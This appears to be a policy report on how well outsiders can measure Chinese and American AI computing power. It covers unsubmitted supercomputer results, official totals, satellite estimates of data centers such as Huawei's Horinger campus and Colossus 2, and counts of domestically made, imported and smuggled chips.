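Chinese machines led the TOP500 list from 2013 to 2017. In June 2019, the South China Morning Post's *China ‘has decided not to fan the flames on supercomputing rivalry’* cited unnamed sources who said that Chinese decision makers had held back their newest supercomputers to avoid adding to trade tensions. These machines could exceed 0.2 exaflop/s, while Summit, the American leader, had reached 0.149. DatacenterDynamics, a trade publication, cites a report that two Chinese systems were provisionally entered that year at about 0.26 and 0.315 exaflop/s, but that the entries disappeared before the list came out.

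Two much faster machines followed. In October 2021 The Next Platform, another trade publication, reported that Sunway OceanLight and Tianhe-3 had each passed one exaflop/s, which no American machine had yet done. Someone at a Chinese facility had given it the first hint in April, unhappy that so much engineering work would get no recognition abroad. At a conference in the United States in November, David Kahaner, the founder of a group that follows Asian technology, put OceanLight at 1.05 exaflop/s on the TOP500's test and Tianhe-3 at 1.3.

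These figures are secondhand. Kahaner said he had heard the Tianhe-3 result only two days earlier. Jack Dongarra, a co-founder of the TOP500, said in 2022 that the list had received no results from either machine and that their performance "remains a mystery," according to the South China Morning Post's *No sign of China’s new supercomputers among world’s Top500*. A year later, Dongarra told Ling in *US guru says China’s supercomputer power may exceed all countries* that the Chinese had not run the tests at all. That conflicts with the 2021 accounts, but the operators could have run the tests without telling him.

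Better evidence came from scientists who used OceanLight. In 2019, Google said that its quantum computer Sycamore took 200 seconds to do a task that would take a conventional supercomputer 10,000 years. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Closing the "Quantum Supremacy" Gap*, simulated the task in 304 seconds on what they called the new Sunway supercomputer. Their largest run used 107,520 processors and sustained 1.2 exaflop/s at 32-bit precision, or 4.4 exaflop/s with a mixture of 32-bit and 16-bit numbers. The paper also gives the peak speed of part of a processor, which implies a peak of about 1.5 exaflop/s for all the processors in the run. These figures make the reports of an exascale machine (one capable of at least one exaflop/s) hard to doubt, although they are not TOP500 scores.

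Researchers entered such papers for the Gordon Bell Prize, a leading award in supercomputing, so the machines' existence was never a well-kept secret. Some of the work was on AI. *BaGuaLu*, for example, describes using more than 37 million of the new Sunway's processor cores to train very large models.

China also publishes its own ranking, which is less informative. DatacenterDynamics noted that the 2024 edition included none of the known exascale machines. The top entry was an unnamed system at an unnamed center, with a measured speed of 0.488 exaflop/s and 15,974,400 cores. That is exactly the number of cores in 40,960 of the 390-core processors described by Liu and colleagues, so the system may be a section of OceanLight or a smaller related machine. However, insideHPC, which read the list through Google Translate, reported 160,000 processors, which does not match that count.

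### When did China stop submitting?

Sources give very different dates. Lockwood's *ISC'26 recap* (2026) gives 2016, insideHPC gives 2017, and Reuters' *China beats US with world's fastest supercomputer* (2026) gives 2023. The number of Chinese systems on the list helps explain the disagreement.

| Edition of the TOP500 | Chinese systems |
|---|---|
| June 2022 | 173 |
| June 2023 | 134 |
| November 2024 | 63 |
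| November 2026 | 18 |

China still had 173 systems on the list in 2022, more than any other country, which is hard to reconcile with a complete stop in 2016 or 2017. More likely, China withheld its leading machines from 2019, and ordinary submissions stopped around 2022 or 2023. Old systems then fell off the list as faster foreign ones replaced them. In mid-2022 a Chinese scientist involved in the work told the South China Morning Post that submissions had "halted indefinitely" (*China’s supercomputer Sunway TaihuLight falls to sixth place*). Zhou Yu, a geographer at Vassar College, cautioned at the time that some Chinese universities were still sending data and that nobody knew whether the government had ordered a halt.

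### Fear of sanctions

The usual explanation is that a high ranking would attract American sanctions. The US government keeps an Entity List of foreign organizations that cannot receive export-controlled American technology without a license, and it has added Chinese supercomputing organizations in several rounds.

| Date | Added to the Entity List | Stated concern |
|---|---|---|
| February 2015 | The builder of the Tianhe machines and three centers that housed them | Work on nuclear explosives |
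| June 2019 | Sugon, an institute in Wuxi and three chip companies | Military uses of supercomputers |
| April 2021 | Four national supercomputing centers and three chip companies | Support for the military and for weapons of mass destruction |

In the first round of restrictions, the US government said it believed that China used Tianhe-1A and Tianhe-2 in "nuclear explosive activities" (Federal Register, 2015). The third round, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2021), covered the centers in Jinan, Shenzhen, Wuxi and Zhengzhou. It required a license for every item under US export rules, and officials were to refuse applications by default.

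The timing gives the explanation some support. According to The Next Platform, the exascale machines ran the TOP500's test in March 2021, and the new restrictions on their builders came a month later. In 2022 the Global Times, a Communist Party tabloid, warned that companies that excelled on the TOP500 might face harsher sanctions. Its editorial *Supercomputing becoming a 'covert war?'* (2024) blamed American policy for the secrecy. The paper has an obvious interest in blaming Washington, but insideHPC also called fear of sanctions the consensus theory.

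Secrecy offered little protection, though. In 2019 China kept its new machines off the list, but the US government still blacklisted five developers a few days after the list appeared. The groups behind the exascale machines had less to lose from being ranked once the United States had blacklisted them too. Secrecy could still protect suppliers that the US government had not yet identified, including any factory outside China that made the chips.

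The Next Platform's contacts, who were outsiders, guessed at two other motives. China may not have wanted to take first place only to lose it within months to Frontier, an American machine then under construction. Or it may have hoped to make the TOP500 less valuable to the United States by refusing to compete.

China's secret supercomputers, OceanLight and Tianhe-3, cannot have prompted the United States to start its own exascale projects. Public dates show that workers were already installing Frontier by November 2021, and that two faster machines, Aurora and El Capitan, were scheduled. The two countries were competing to reach one exaflop/s, a goal both had made public before China became secretive about its machines.

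### LineShine

LineShine, which uses chips designed in China, took first place in June 2026. Experts were more surprised that it appeared on the list at all than by its speed. The machine was partly expected. Kahaner had said in 2021 that the national center in Shenzhen planned a two-exaflop machine for 2022, and that it would probably be late because the United States had restricted the company behind its intended chips. LineShine is at the same center but uses a different processor. News outlets had also reported details of its design from research papers a few months before its debut.

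Experts interviewed by Reuters thought China wanted recognition for its chip design. Jimmy Goodrich, a technology policy researcher at the University of California, said China hoped to persuade the world that export controls are useless. The machine's energy efficiency is reasonable evidence of China's skill in chip design. It performs about 52 billion calculations a second per watt, compared with 61 billion for El Capitan, which uses advanced American chips.

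The designers gave Dongarra a simpler reason, according to Techstrong IT: they had built LineShine without government funding, so they were free to submit it and to compete for scientific awards. They have since entered 14 papers for the Gordon Bell Prize, The Next Web reported in *China takes the supercomputer crown without US chips*. The funding claim is hard to assess because the state is involved in the project. *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (Dongarra, 2026) lists the national center as one of the machine's designers and builders.

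LineShine's builders may also have risked little by publishing a score, because the United States had already blacklisted the Shenzhen center in April 2021. The blacklist gives "Shenzhen Cloud Computing Center" as one of the center's aliases, the same name that the TOP500 gives for LineShine's builder. The builders have not disclosed the most sensitive information, which is who manufactured the processors and how. Naming the factory would show American officials where to apply pressure. Reports link the chip work to Huawei.

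China's fear of a reaction was at least partly justified. Soon after the announcement, Goodrich called for stronger American controls on exporting ordinary processors to China and manufacturing them for China, because LineShine uses no specialized AI chips.

The next list gave no sign that China had changed its policy. In the November edition (TOP500, 2026), the ten fastest machines were the same as in June, and no other large Chinese system had appeared. Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026) put China seventh by number of systems, with 18 to the United States' 163. Tianhe-3 and OceanLight were not listed, though they would have placed fourth and fifth if Kahaner's figures are right.

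### A modest computer for AI

Despite its rank, LineShine is a small machine for AI. How small depends on the numerical precision and on whether one uses the measured speed or the theoretical peak.

| Type of speed | Exaflop/s |
|---|---|
| 64-bit, measured for the TOP500 | 2.198 |
| Mixed precision, measured | 7.92 |
| AI training, measured on 40,960 chips | 1.54 |
| 16-bit, theoretical peak | about 11 |
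| 8-bit, theoretical peak | about 44 |

The first two figures come from the TOP500. The third, from TechRadar's *China unveils a CPU-only supercomputer capable of 1.54 exaflops*, is lower because a real training run spends much of its time moving data. The theoretical peaks are the number of chips multiplied by the peak speed of each chip. LineShine has 13,789,440 cores, with 304 per chip, so it has 45,360 chips. Lockwood puts each chip's peak at 240 trillion calculations per second at 16 bits and 960 trillion at 8 bits. The same method gives a 64-bit peak of 2.74 exaflop/s, which agrees with the TOP500's figure.

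One Huawei AI data center, at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, has an estimated theoretical peak of 160 exa-operations a second at 8 bits, about four times LineShine's theoretical peak at the same precision. The figure is about 20 times LineShine's measured 7.92 exaflop/s, but most of that gap comes from comparing a theoretical maximum with a measured result.

Even this comparison is rough. LineShine's 8-bit figure is for whole-number arithmetic, which is more useful for running finished models than for training them. The Horinger figure is an outside estimate, and nobody has published a test of the whole site. Both sites would also run well below their peak speeds in practice, probably by different amounts.

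On paper, LineShine equals about 22,000 H100e, less than 1% of ChinaTalk's central estimate for Chinese AI compute. Matching OceanLight's best mixed-precision result, 4.4 exaflop/s, would take fewer than 5,000 H100s running at peak 16-bit speed, or perhaps twice as many in real use. OceanLight was an impressive AI machine in 2021, before the H100 existed, but it would make little difference to the US-China balance today.

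There may be more machines like these. DatacenterDynamics mentions a third exascale system thought to have started in 2023, and up to ten more reportedly in development in 2022. If all ten exist and each matches LineShine, together they would add about 220,000 H100e, far less than the uncertainty in ChinaTalk's estimate. In 2024, Dongarra told the Wall Street Journal that China had faster machines than Frontier but had not submitted results, according to Tom's Hardware's *Supercomputing icon warns that China could have the world's fastest supercomputers*. Even if he was right, his claim would have been of little use to planners worried about AI, though more useful to those worried about nuclear weapons design, which needs the 64-bit precision at which these machines excel.

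### China's official total

China does publish a national figure for computing power, which the South China Morning Post reported in April 2026 as 1,882 exaflop/s. That is about 190 times the combined 9.9 exaflop/s of the ten fastest machines on the TOP500, including the American ones, but the ratio is not a reliable comparison of their computing power.

The TOP500 sum adds up measured 64-bit speeds. A national total normally adds up the speeds that manufacturers claim, and it covers equipment in many data centers, most of which nobody would enter in a supercomputer ranking. The number of chips that a national total implies depends on the numerical precision assumed.

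| Precision assumed for 1,882 exaflop/s | H100s with the same peak speed |
|---|---|
| 64-bit | about 28 million |
| 16-bit | about 1.9 million |
| 8-bit | about 950,000 |

The first reading is not believable, because ChinaTalk estimates the entire world's AI compute at 20 million H100e. The second is the most plausible. It is near the bottom of ChinaTalk's estimate for China, which is 1.8 to 4.8 million H100e. An official count should be roughly there if it leaves out chips that Chinese firms rent abroad and misses some of the smuggled ones. The match could still be a coincidence, because the official total may include ordinary servers that ChinaTalk did not count.

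Comparing official figures over time is risky for the same reason. In 2023, China set a target of just over 300 exaflop/s by 2025, and the total reported in 2026 is about six times that. China has built a great deal of computing capacity since 2023, but if the two figures used different precisions, part of the increase comes from that difference.

A foreign analyst could use the total only as a rough check on other estimates, because it does not show who owns the chips or how many are in use. Local officials who have built a computing center also have a reason to report its full rated speed even if it has few customers.

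### What the United States keeps private

The US government publishes the speed of its best-known supercomputers but discloses less about what some of them do. The Department of Energy's El Capitan, Frontier and Aurora hold second to fourth place on the TOP500. A Chinese analyst can look up El Capitan's speed to four digits, but the machine's main job is to help maintain the nuclear arsenal, and that work is secret.

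Intelligence agencies disclose much less. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and breaks codes, does not publish the capacity of its computers. In 2021 the manufacturer Hewlett Packard Enterprise announced a $2 billion contract to supply the agency with high-performance computing over ten years. The price shows that the NSA was buying a lot of computing power, but not the exact amount or its purpose.

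Companies own most American AI compute, and most of them do not enter the TOP500 either. Microsoft's Eagle, in seventh place with 0.56 exaflop/s, is the only machine in the top ten owned by a cloud company. Pilz and colleagues judged in 2025 that xAI's Colossus, the predecessor of Colossus 2, was probably already more powerful than El Capitan. Goodrich told Reuters that LineShine "would not crack the top five" if the largest cloud companies submitted their systems. The ranking therefore omits far more American computing power than Chinese.

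Companies like to announce their largest computing sites, but they say far less about how they use them. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it left the training compute, hardware and model size out of its technical report, citing competition and safety. Outsiders now estimate the compute behind most leading American models without the developers' help.

It can also be hard to learn who uses a data center. Developers often buy land through companies with uninformative names and ask local officials to sign nondisclosure agreements. Once a site opens, its owner may rent the chips to an AI company, a bank or a government agency without naming the customer. A foreign observer might know roughly how many chips a site has but be unable to tell whether they are being used to train a model for the armed forces.

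The most advanced models may also be secret for a while. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, about seven months before the public saw it. A rival who judged American AI by the products on sale during those months would have underestimated it. Better data on chips would only partly correct this error, because an unreleased model can run on the same machines as existing products.

The United States does not publish a national total like China's, though for a short time it had the beginnings of an unpublished one. In October 2023 President Joe Biden ordered companies to report to the government any AI computing cluster with a theoretical peak above 100 exa-operations a second, including its location. Horinger would have been large enough to qualify, but LineShine would not. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Even if it had stayed in force, the reports would have gone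 only to the US government and would have left out any computing power spread over smaller clusters.

American companies mostly keep these secrets from one another and from their customers. But Chinese planners still lack the numbers, whatever the motive, and have some reason to suspect that the US government knows more than it publishes. Because the motive is commercial, an agreement between the two governments would not be enough to end this secrecy. The US government would also have to require companies to disclose information that it does not currently collect.

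## Satellite images: measuring data centers from above

A large AI data center produces so much heat that its cooling equipment usually sits on the roof or beside the building, where commercial satellites can photograph it. Outsiders can use these photographs to estimate the site's computing power without the owner's help. If the estimates are good enough, neither the US nor China has to assume the worst about the other's biggest sites.

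### From cooling fans to chips

Epoch AI has published a detailed method, which begins with finding the site. Its researchers follow up news reports, company announcements and existing lists. In the images, they look for cooling units with fans, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation, which together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse or factory. They can also recognize designs they have seen before. After reading that Amazon had data centers somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, they identified the site because its buildings matched an Amazon data center in Indiana. CIA analysts recognized Soviet missile sites in much the same way.

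The researchers then count and measure the cooling units. From the specifications of hundreds of commercial products, they worked out how much heat a unit can remove, given its type and the number and size of its fans. Computers turn practically all their electricity into heat, so the cooling capacity indicates how much power they can use:

IT power = heat removed per unit × number of units / cooling overhead

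IT power is the electricity the servers and networking equipment can draw. The overhead, a number slightly above 1, allows for heat from other sources such as lighting. At a Google site in Omaha, Nebraska, the researchers counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW). A permit document listed almost exactly the same figure.

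Next they judge when each building started running, and then fill it with chips:

number of chips = IT power / (power per chip × overhead for servers and networking)

The result depends on which chips are inside. If the owner has not said, Epoch AI assumes that the building holds the chips the owner was buying about three months before it opened. It then multiplies the number of chips by the peak 8-bit speed of each to get the site's total computing power, and converts that to H100e.

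### Huawei's campus at Horinger

*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) applied this method to one of China's largest AI data centers, in Inner Mongolia. The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-story buildings. In the north zone, one building had only three cooling towers and a few small chillers on its roof, and its neighbor had no visible cooling at all. AI servers use far more power in the same space than ordinary servers and need more cooling, so Cottier and Bye left that zone out. Four buildings in the other two zones had dense cooling equipment.

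Several details suggested that some of these buildings were running. One image showed water vapor above a cooling tower. In another, the fans had colored "ghosts," which appear when the blades are moving because the satellite records each color at a slightly different moment. The table shows the full calculation, including a correction for empty racks from Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026).

| Step | Result |
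|---|---|
| Power that the cooling of all four buildings could support | 286 MW |
| After assuming that about 76% of the racks are in use | 216 MW |
| In the three buildings already running | 170 MW |
| Chips in those buildings | about 105,000 Ascend 910C and 8,000 Ascend 910B |
| Computing power | 81,000 H100e |

Cottier and Bye inferred the mix of chips from Huawei's estimated sales four months before each building opened. A 910C counts as about 0.76 H100e, so these newer chips account for nearly all of the total. The 90% interval is 36,000 to 141,000 H100e.

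The images also showed expansions long before they opened. Workers began clearing land in October 2023, and the first building was running by June 2025. Only one new building was under construction in August 2026, and Epoch AI does not expect it to open until early 2028. A rival who watched the campus would have more than a year to react to each expansion, and so would have less reason to build early to guard against a sudden jump.

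### How wrong the estimate could be

SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis had about 1.11 million H100e in August 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026). That is about 14 times Horinger's computing power on 5.6 times the electrical power, because its Nvidia chips do about 2.5 times as much computing per megawatt. Epoch AI has since raised its figure to 1.475 million, or about 18 times Horinger's. Even if Horinger were at the top of its interval, Colossus 2 would have had nearly eight times as much computing power in August.

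The figure for Colossus 2 is much more certain than the one for Horinger, where Cottier and Bye had to infer both the power and the number of chips. SpaceX gave the number of chips and their power in a filing to US securities regulators, so the images served mainly as a check. Images from September 2025 showed 121 chillers, enough for about 200 MW, and the filing listed about 210 MW for the first cluster of 110,000 chips.

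Estimating power from cooling is one large source of error. Depending on how the operator runs it, a cooling unit can remove twice or half as much heat as the model predicts. Errors have been smaller in practice. Epoch AI's estimates were 77% to 118% of the figures it had for comparison, and further analysis suggests that 80% of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. But the researchers tuned the model on those same figures, so it may be less accurate at other sites. Misidentifying the equipment can cause a much bigger error. At Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin, the researchers first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and calculated 1.5 gigawatts, which is unrealistic for a building of that size.

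At Horinger, a typical error in the power estimate alone would produce a 90% range of very roughly 53,000 to 125,000 H100e. The published interval is wider, so the racks and chips must also add considerable uncertainty. The 76% occupancy rate is an average for the whole Horinger New Area. If Huawei had filled its AI buildings, they would have about 107,000 H100e instead of 81,000.

A wrong guess about the chips could matter more than either of these. If the campus used the same chips as Colossus 2, 170 MW would support about 200,000 H100e, well above the top of the interval. That is unlikely on a campus owned by Huawei, which designs its own chips, but harder to rule out where the owner is unknown. Epoch AI also uses sales estimates to decide which chips a site holds, so any errors in those estimates carry over into its site figures, which cannot be used as an independent check on the estimates.

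### Checking what companies announce

Satellite images are more reliable for tracking construction progress. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares companies' announcements with images of two sites. Its author, a trained imagery analyst, had also worked on Epoch AI's project, so the two efforts are not fully independent.

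One site is a 100 MW data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. On April 21, 2025, its builder, Khazna, announced that the steel structures were complete. A satellite image taken 18 days earlier shows unfinished foundations, and the visible steelwork was only nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures," but its schedule also slipped. It first promised to open the site by the third quarter of 2025, and later gave December 2026 as the opening date for the first phase.

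The other site is Colossus 1, the older neighbor of Colossus 2. In April 2025, photographs from an airplane showed 35 gas turbines there, although the company's permits covered 15. After public complaints, the company began removing the extra turbines, and a satellite image from October shows 12. This is a small example of monitoring compliance from above, which worked because turbines are large, outdoors and easy to count.

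Epoch AI's researchers found a similar exaggeration at Colossus 2. When Elon Musk announced that the site had reached one gigawatt, they could find only about 350 MW of cooling, according to 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*. The site had come close to a gigawatt by June 2026. By exposing such exaggerations, photographs could reduce the pressure on a rival to build.

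The Federation of American Scientists found images much less useful for discovering a site that nobody has reported. Data centers vary in design, and many look like other industrial buildings. Small ones may occupy ordinary offices or warehouses. Clouds can block the view, and a recent high-resolution image can cost several thousand dollars, though a government could easily afford that. The researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz had argued in late 2024 that images reveal little about the number and type of chips or the power they use. The federation agrees that images cannot show the chips, but defends using them to make broad estimates of capacity. It adds that images taken during construction sometimes show a data hall's foundations, from which an analyst might work out how many rows of racks the hall will hold.

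Heat sensors could add more information. HotSat-2, a commercial satellite that went into orbit in March 2026, can make thermal images at 3.5 meters per pixel. The study suggests that warm roofs, chillers and substations would probably show up at that resolution, but it did not test this. It recommends using satellite images alongside other sources to verify compliance with a future AI agreement. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites, already has a team that analyzes satellite images.

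### How much of each country the lists cover

*US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Epoch AI's list included just over 60 sites, three of them in China, and covered about 27% of the world's AI compute. By September, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the list had grown to 86 sites and covered 44%. The increase was too fast to come mainly from new construction, and most of it came from researchers finding sites that already existed. The latest coverage estimate is 46%, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%, so the share of compute missing from the list is uncertain.

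The list covers the two countries very unevenly. About 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 is in the United States, so the list would cover about 64% of American compute if every site on it were American. Some sites are foreign, so the true share is probably a little lower, perhaps around 60%.

In China, the largest known sites make up much less of the total. Cottier and Bye searched widely and found only two that probably match or slightly exceed Horinger: Huawei's campus in Wuhu and the data center company VNET's campus in Ulanqab, which, like Horinger, is in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) estimates that the VNET campus has 123,000 H100e. If Wuhu is about as large as Horinger, the three sites have roughly 10% of the 2.8 million H100e in ChinaTalk's central estimate. That estimate includes chips that Chinese firms rent abroad, so the sites' share of computing power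 inside China would be higher. In a separate analysis of demand, ChinaTalk calculated a minimum of about 558,000 H100e, and the three sites would have about half of that.

Commercial researchers have looked much more widely. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) describes a database from the research firm SemiAnalysis that tracks more than 1,000 Chinese data centers with over 24 gigawatts of capacity. The United States has 56 gigawatts, though both figures include ordinary data centers as well as AI sites. Published estimates for China had differed by a factor of 15, which Everlyn and her colleagues blame on unlisted companies and sources that are mostly in Chinese. Some of the apparent secrecy is therefore a lack of foreign attention. Even at Horinger, a local government notice showed when workers had finished the fourth building.

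An incomplete list of data centers may be enough to judge which country has more computing power. The five largest sites on Epoch AI's list, all American, together have about 4.9 million H100e, slightly more than the top of ChinaTalk's range for all Chinese compute. Counting the other American sites would widen the gap, so China could be ahead only if it had an enormous amount of compute that nobody has found.

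### How large a site could go unnoticed?

One H100 draws up to 700 watts. Epoch AI's *Estimation* multiplies this by 1.82 to account for the rest of the server and for network equipment, so 100,000 H100s need about 130 MW, plus power for cooling. According to Epoch AI, 50 MW is enough to power a small city such as Albany, New York. Different chips need very different amounts of power to do the same computing. The last two rows of the table are derived from the estimates for Horinger and Colossus 2.

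| Chips | Power for 100,000 H100e, before cooling |
|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | about 130 MW |
| Mostly Huawei Ascend 910C, as at Horinger | about 210 MW |
| Nvidia B200 and B300, as at Colossus 2 | about 85 MW |

A secret Chinese project that used these Huawei chips would therefore be easier to spot than one of the same capacity that used Nvidia's newer chips.

Public researchers concede that they miss many smaller sites. Epoch AI warns that data centers below 100 MW could add up to a significant amount of compute. It is more confident about the largest sites, and says in the notes to *Largest AI Data Center* that few sites larger than the ones it has identified are likely to exist. A single site of around 100,000 H100e, among more than 1,000 Chinese data centers, could plausibly stay off public lists for a year or more, even if outsiders knew about the building, because they might not realize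 that it was full of AI chips. Intelligence agencies have better satellites and other sources, so governments probably know at least as much as public lists show.

Missing one site of 100,000 H100e would no longer change the balance between the two countries. In September 2024, that was the capacity of Colossus 1, then the largest AI data center in the world. The record has since doubled about every seven months, according to Epoch AI. The same capacity is now less than a tenth of Colossus 2's and under 4% of ChinaTalk's central estimate for China.

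A secret data center that rivaled Colossus 2 would be much harder to overlook. With Horinger's mix of chips, matching even Colossus 2's August capacity would take about 2.3 gigawatts, roughly the output of two large nuclear reactors and nearly twice the power of the largest known AI data center. Such a site would need power stations or heavy transmission lines, large substations and years of construction.

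A large undercount is more likely to come from many small sites. Twenty sites of 50 MW each, with chips like Horinger's, would have about 480,000 H100e, or about 17% of ChinaTalk's central estimate. They could run finished models for users with little difficulty. Training one very large model across them would be less efficient, because the chips in a training run constantly exchange data and distance slows this down. Everlyn and her colleagues report that China routinely builds 100 MW data centers in under 12 months, so a list of smaller sites can soon be out of date.

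Building underground would hide the computers from view, but they would still need the same electricity and give off the same heat, and satellites can often detect large excavations. One site that has drawn public suspicion is a military complex in southwest Beijing. In *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*, Webster, a senior fellow at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, argues that the complex's size and tight security would suit a secret project to build AGI. Webster cites Financial Times reports that it covers about 1,500 acres, ten times the area of the Pentagon, and shows signs of underground construction.

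In a preliminary review, Webster found no public evidence of large AI computing facilities at the complex. The essay adds that the Chinese government would conceal the evidence if it were committed to such a project. That may be true, but it applies to any large guarded site in either country. US Air Force intelligence reasoned similarly during the missile gap. A new power supply far larger than a command center needs would strengthen the suspicion.

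### What photographs leave out

Satellite images do not show who is using a data center's computers, and better images would do little to settle what a rival intends. In May 2026 the AI company Anthropic agreed to use the entire capacity of Colossus 1, about 276,000 H100e, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026). Epoch AI noted that a satellite image taken in June shows no major change since February apart from some solar panels beside the site. An observer relying on images alone would still have credited more than three times Horinger's computing power to the wrong developer. For VNET's campus, Epoch AI lists ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, as both the owner and the user of the chips, but labels each entry "speculative."

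The purpose of a site is just as hard to see. TechNode (2026) reported that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips at a data center in Inner Mongolia to run its models for users, and that it has no current plans to train models on them. That information came from people familiar with the project. A satellite could confirm that the finished building has the necessary cooling, but not that DeepSeek has kept to this plan.

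An observer also can't tell how well the chips are working. Moving fans and water vapor show that a building is using power, but not how much useful computing it does. Epoch AI estimates that a site's average consumption is typically 60% to 80% of its power capacity, and computers can draw power while they wait for data. An H100e figure describes what the chips could do at full speed, with no allowance for poor software, failures or a lack of customers. In ChinaTalk's demand analysis, the same AI services could come from a minimum of 558,000 H100e, or from 2.8 million if Chinese companies use only 20% of their whole fleet's capacity.

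## Chip counts: production, smuggling and rented computing

A data center can escape every list made from satellite images, but its chips had to come from somewhere. Few companies design advanced AI chips, and most of them publish sales figures. Analysts can therefore estimate a country's compute without finding a single building, by adding up the chips it could have obtained:

compute available to China = chips made in China + legal imports + smuggled chips + chips rented abroad

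ChinaTalk's estimate of 2.8 million H100e is a sum of this kind, covering chips obtained up to about the end of 2025.

| Source of chips | Central estimate (H100e) | 90% range | High end divided by low end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made in China | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million | 2.0 |
| Imported legally | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 1.4 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million | 7 |
| Rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million | 3 |

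ChinaTalk's range for the total, 1.8 to 4.8 million, runs almost exactly from the sum of the four estimates' low ends to the sum of their high ends. This is cautious, because the total would be near either end only if all four estimates were badly wrong in the same direction. If the errors were independent, the 90% range would be very roughly 2.2 to 4 million.

The total is correct only if each chip is counted once. A Huawei chip with smuggled memory counts as one Chinese chip, with no separate entry for the memory. Huawei's output already includes the chips at Horinger, so a satellite estimate of the site can help check the total but should not be added to it. In comparisons between countries, a server that an American company owns and a Chinese company rents could be counted in both countries' totals.

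### What the controls let through

Legal imports are the easiest to count, and they show how the American rules have changed. The table gives ChinaTalk's figures for Nvidia's chips. AMD, a smaller American chip designer, also sold China about 22,000 H100e.

| Chip | When China could buy it | Chips bought | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2020 to October 2022 | 198,000 | 62,000 |
| A800 | until October 2023 | 121,000 | 38,000 |
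| H800 | until October 2023 | 116,000 | 116,000 |
| H20 | until April 2025 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 |

The first broad controls, in October 2022, restricted chips by their calculating speed and the speed of their links to other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which calculated about as fast as the A100 and H100 but had slower links. A year later the Commerce Department set much stricter limits on calculating speed. Nvidia then designed the H20, which has about 15% of the H100's calculating speed but plenty of fast memory. China bought nearly 13 times as many H20s as H800s but got only about twice the computing power from them.

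In April 2025 the US government began requiring a license for the H20 too. It lifted that restriction in July, but China then restricted H20 imports. In December 2025 President Trump approved exports of the H200, a version of the H100 with more memory, subject to a 25% surcharge. TechInsights' *Trump Approves H200 Exports to China* (2025) put the H200's performance at 13 times the H20's, but it used a figure for the H200 that includes the speedup from skipping zeros and one for the H20 that doesn't. The ratio is about 6.7 when both chips are measured the same way. ChinaTalk left H200 orders out of its total because they were unconfirmed and seemed to be held up by regulatory uncertainty.

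### Huawei's output depends on memory

Chinese-made chips are now the largest source of new compute inside China, and Huawei makes most of them. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) multiplied the number of chips by the performance of each and estimated that Huawei would produce about 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. The full study, published by Epoch AI, forecasts that Huawei will make 1.5 million chips with a combined 880,000 H100e, and that Nvidia will ship 5.9 million with 23 million H100e.

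The main limit on Huawei's chip production is its supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory placed beside the processor to keep it supplied with data. Chinese firms built up more than 10 million stacks of foreign HBM before US controls on it took effect in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. The table divides Huawei's 2026 output by the source of its memory. The last column is calculated from the speed of each chip, so its total differs slightly from the published total.

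| Memory | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | about 380,000 |
| Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | about 330,000 |
| Chinese HBM | 240,000 | about 120,000 |
| Other smuggled HBM | 80,000 | about 40,000 |

More than 40% of Huawei's computing power in 2026 therefore depends on foreign memory. This also explains why some estimates of Chinese production are much lower. If an analyst counts only chips with Chinese HBM, to see what China could sustain without foreign supplies, the gap with Nvidia widens from about 25 times to nearly 200. Epoch AI breaks that larger gap into two parts:

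gap in output = gap in usable HBM × gap in computing power per unit of memory

In 2026 the gap is 73 × 2.7, or about 200 times. Epoch AI expects it to be 11 × 9, or about 100 times, by 2028, as Chinese memory production grows and Nvidia's chips pull further ahead. The 2026 gap is only 71 times for memory bandwidth, which matters more for running models.

The choice of numerical precision can also lower an estimate. IFP, an American think tank, calculated that without chip exports to China or smuggling, the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much of the AI compute produced in 2026 as China. The higher figure is based on the faster 4-bit speed of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, and the lower one is based on 8-bit speed, which Epoch AI also uses.

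Estimates based on processor production are far higher than those based on memory supply. SemiAnalysis calculated that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, could make tens of millions of Huawei processors a year if it used all its advanced production lines for them. Both estimates can be right, because a processor is of little use without memory. An analyst who saw only the processor factories would greatly overestimate China's output of usable chips.

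The gap is unlikely to close this decade. In Epoch AI's optimistic case, Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030, which is less than a fifth of what Nvidia could make in 2028. The figures may also overstate what Huawei's chips can do in practice. DeepSeek tried to train a model on them with help from Huawei's engineers, but could not complete a training run and went back to Nvidia.

### Counting smuggled chips

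Nobody publishes sales figures for smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100e into China through 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate combines two kinds of evidence in a simulation that repeatedly draws random values for each uncertain quantity.

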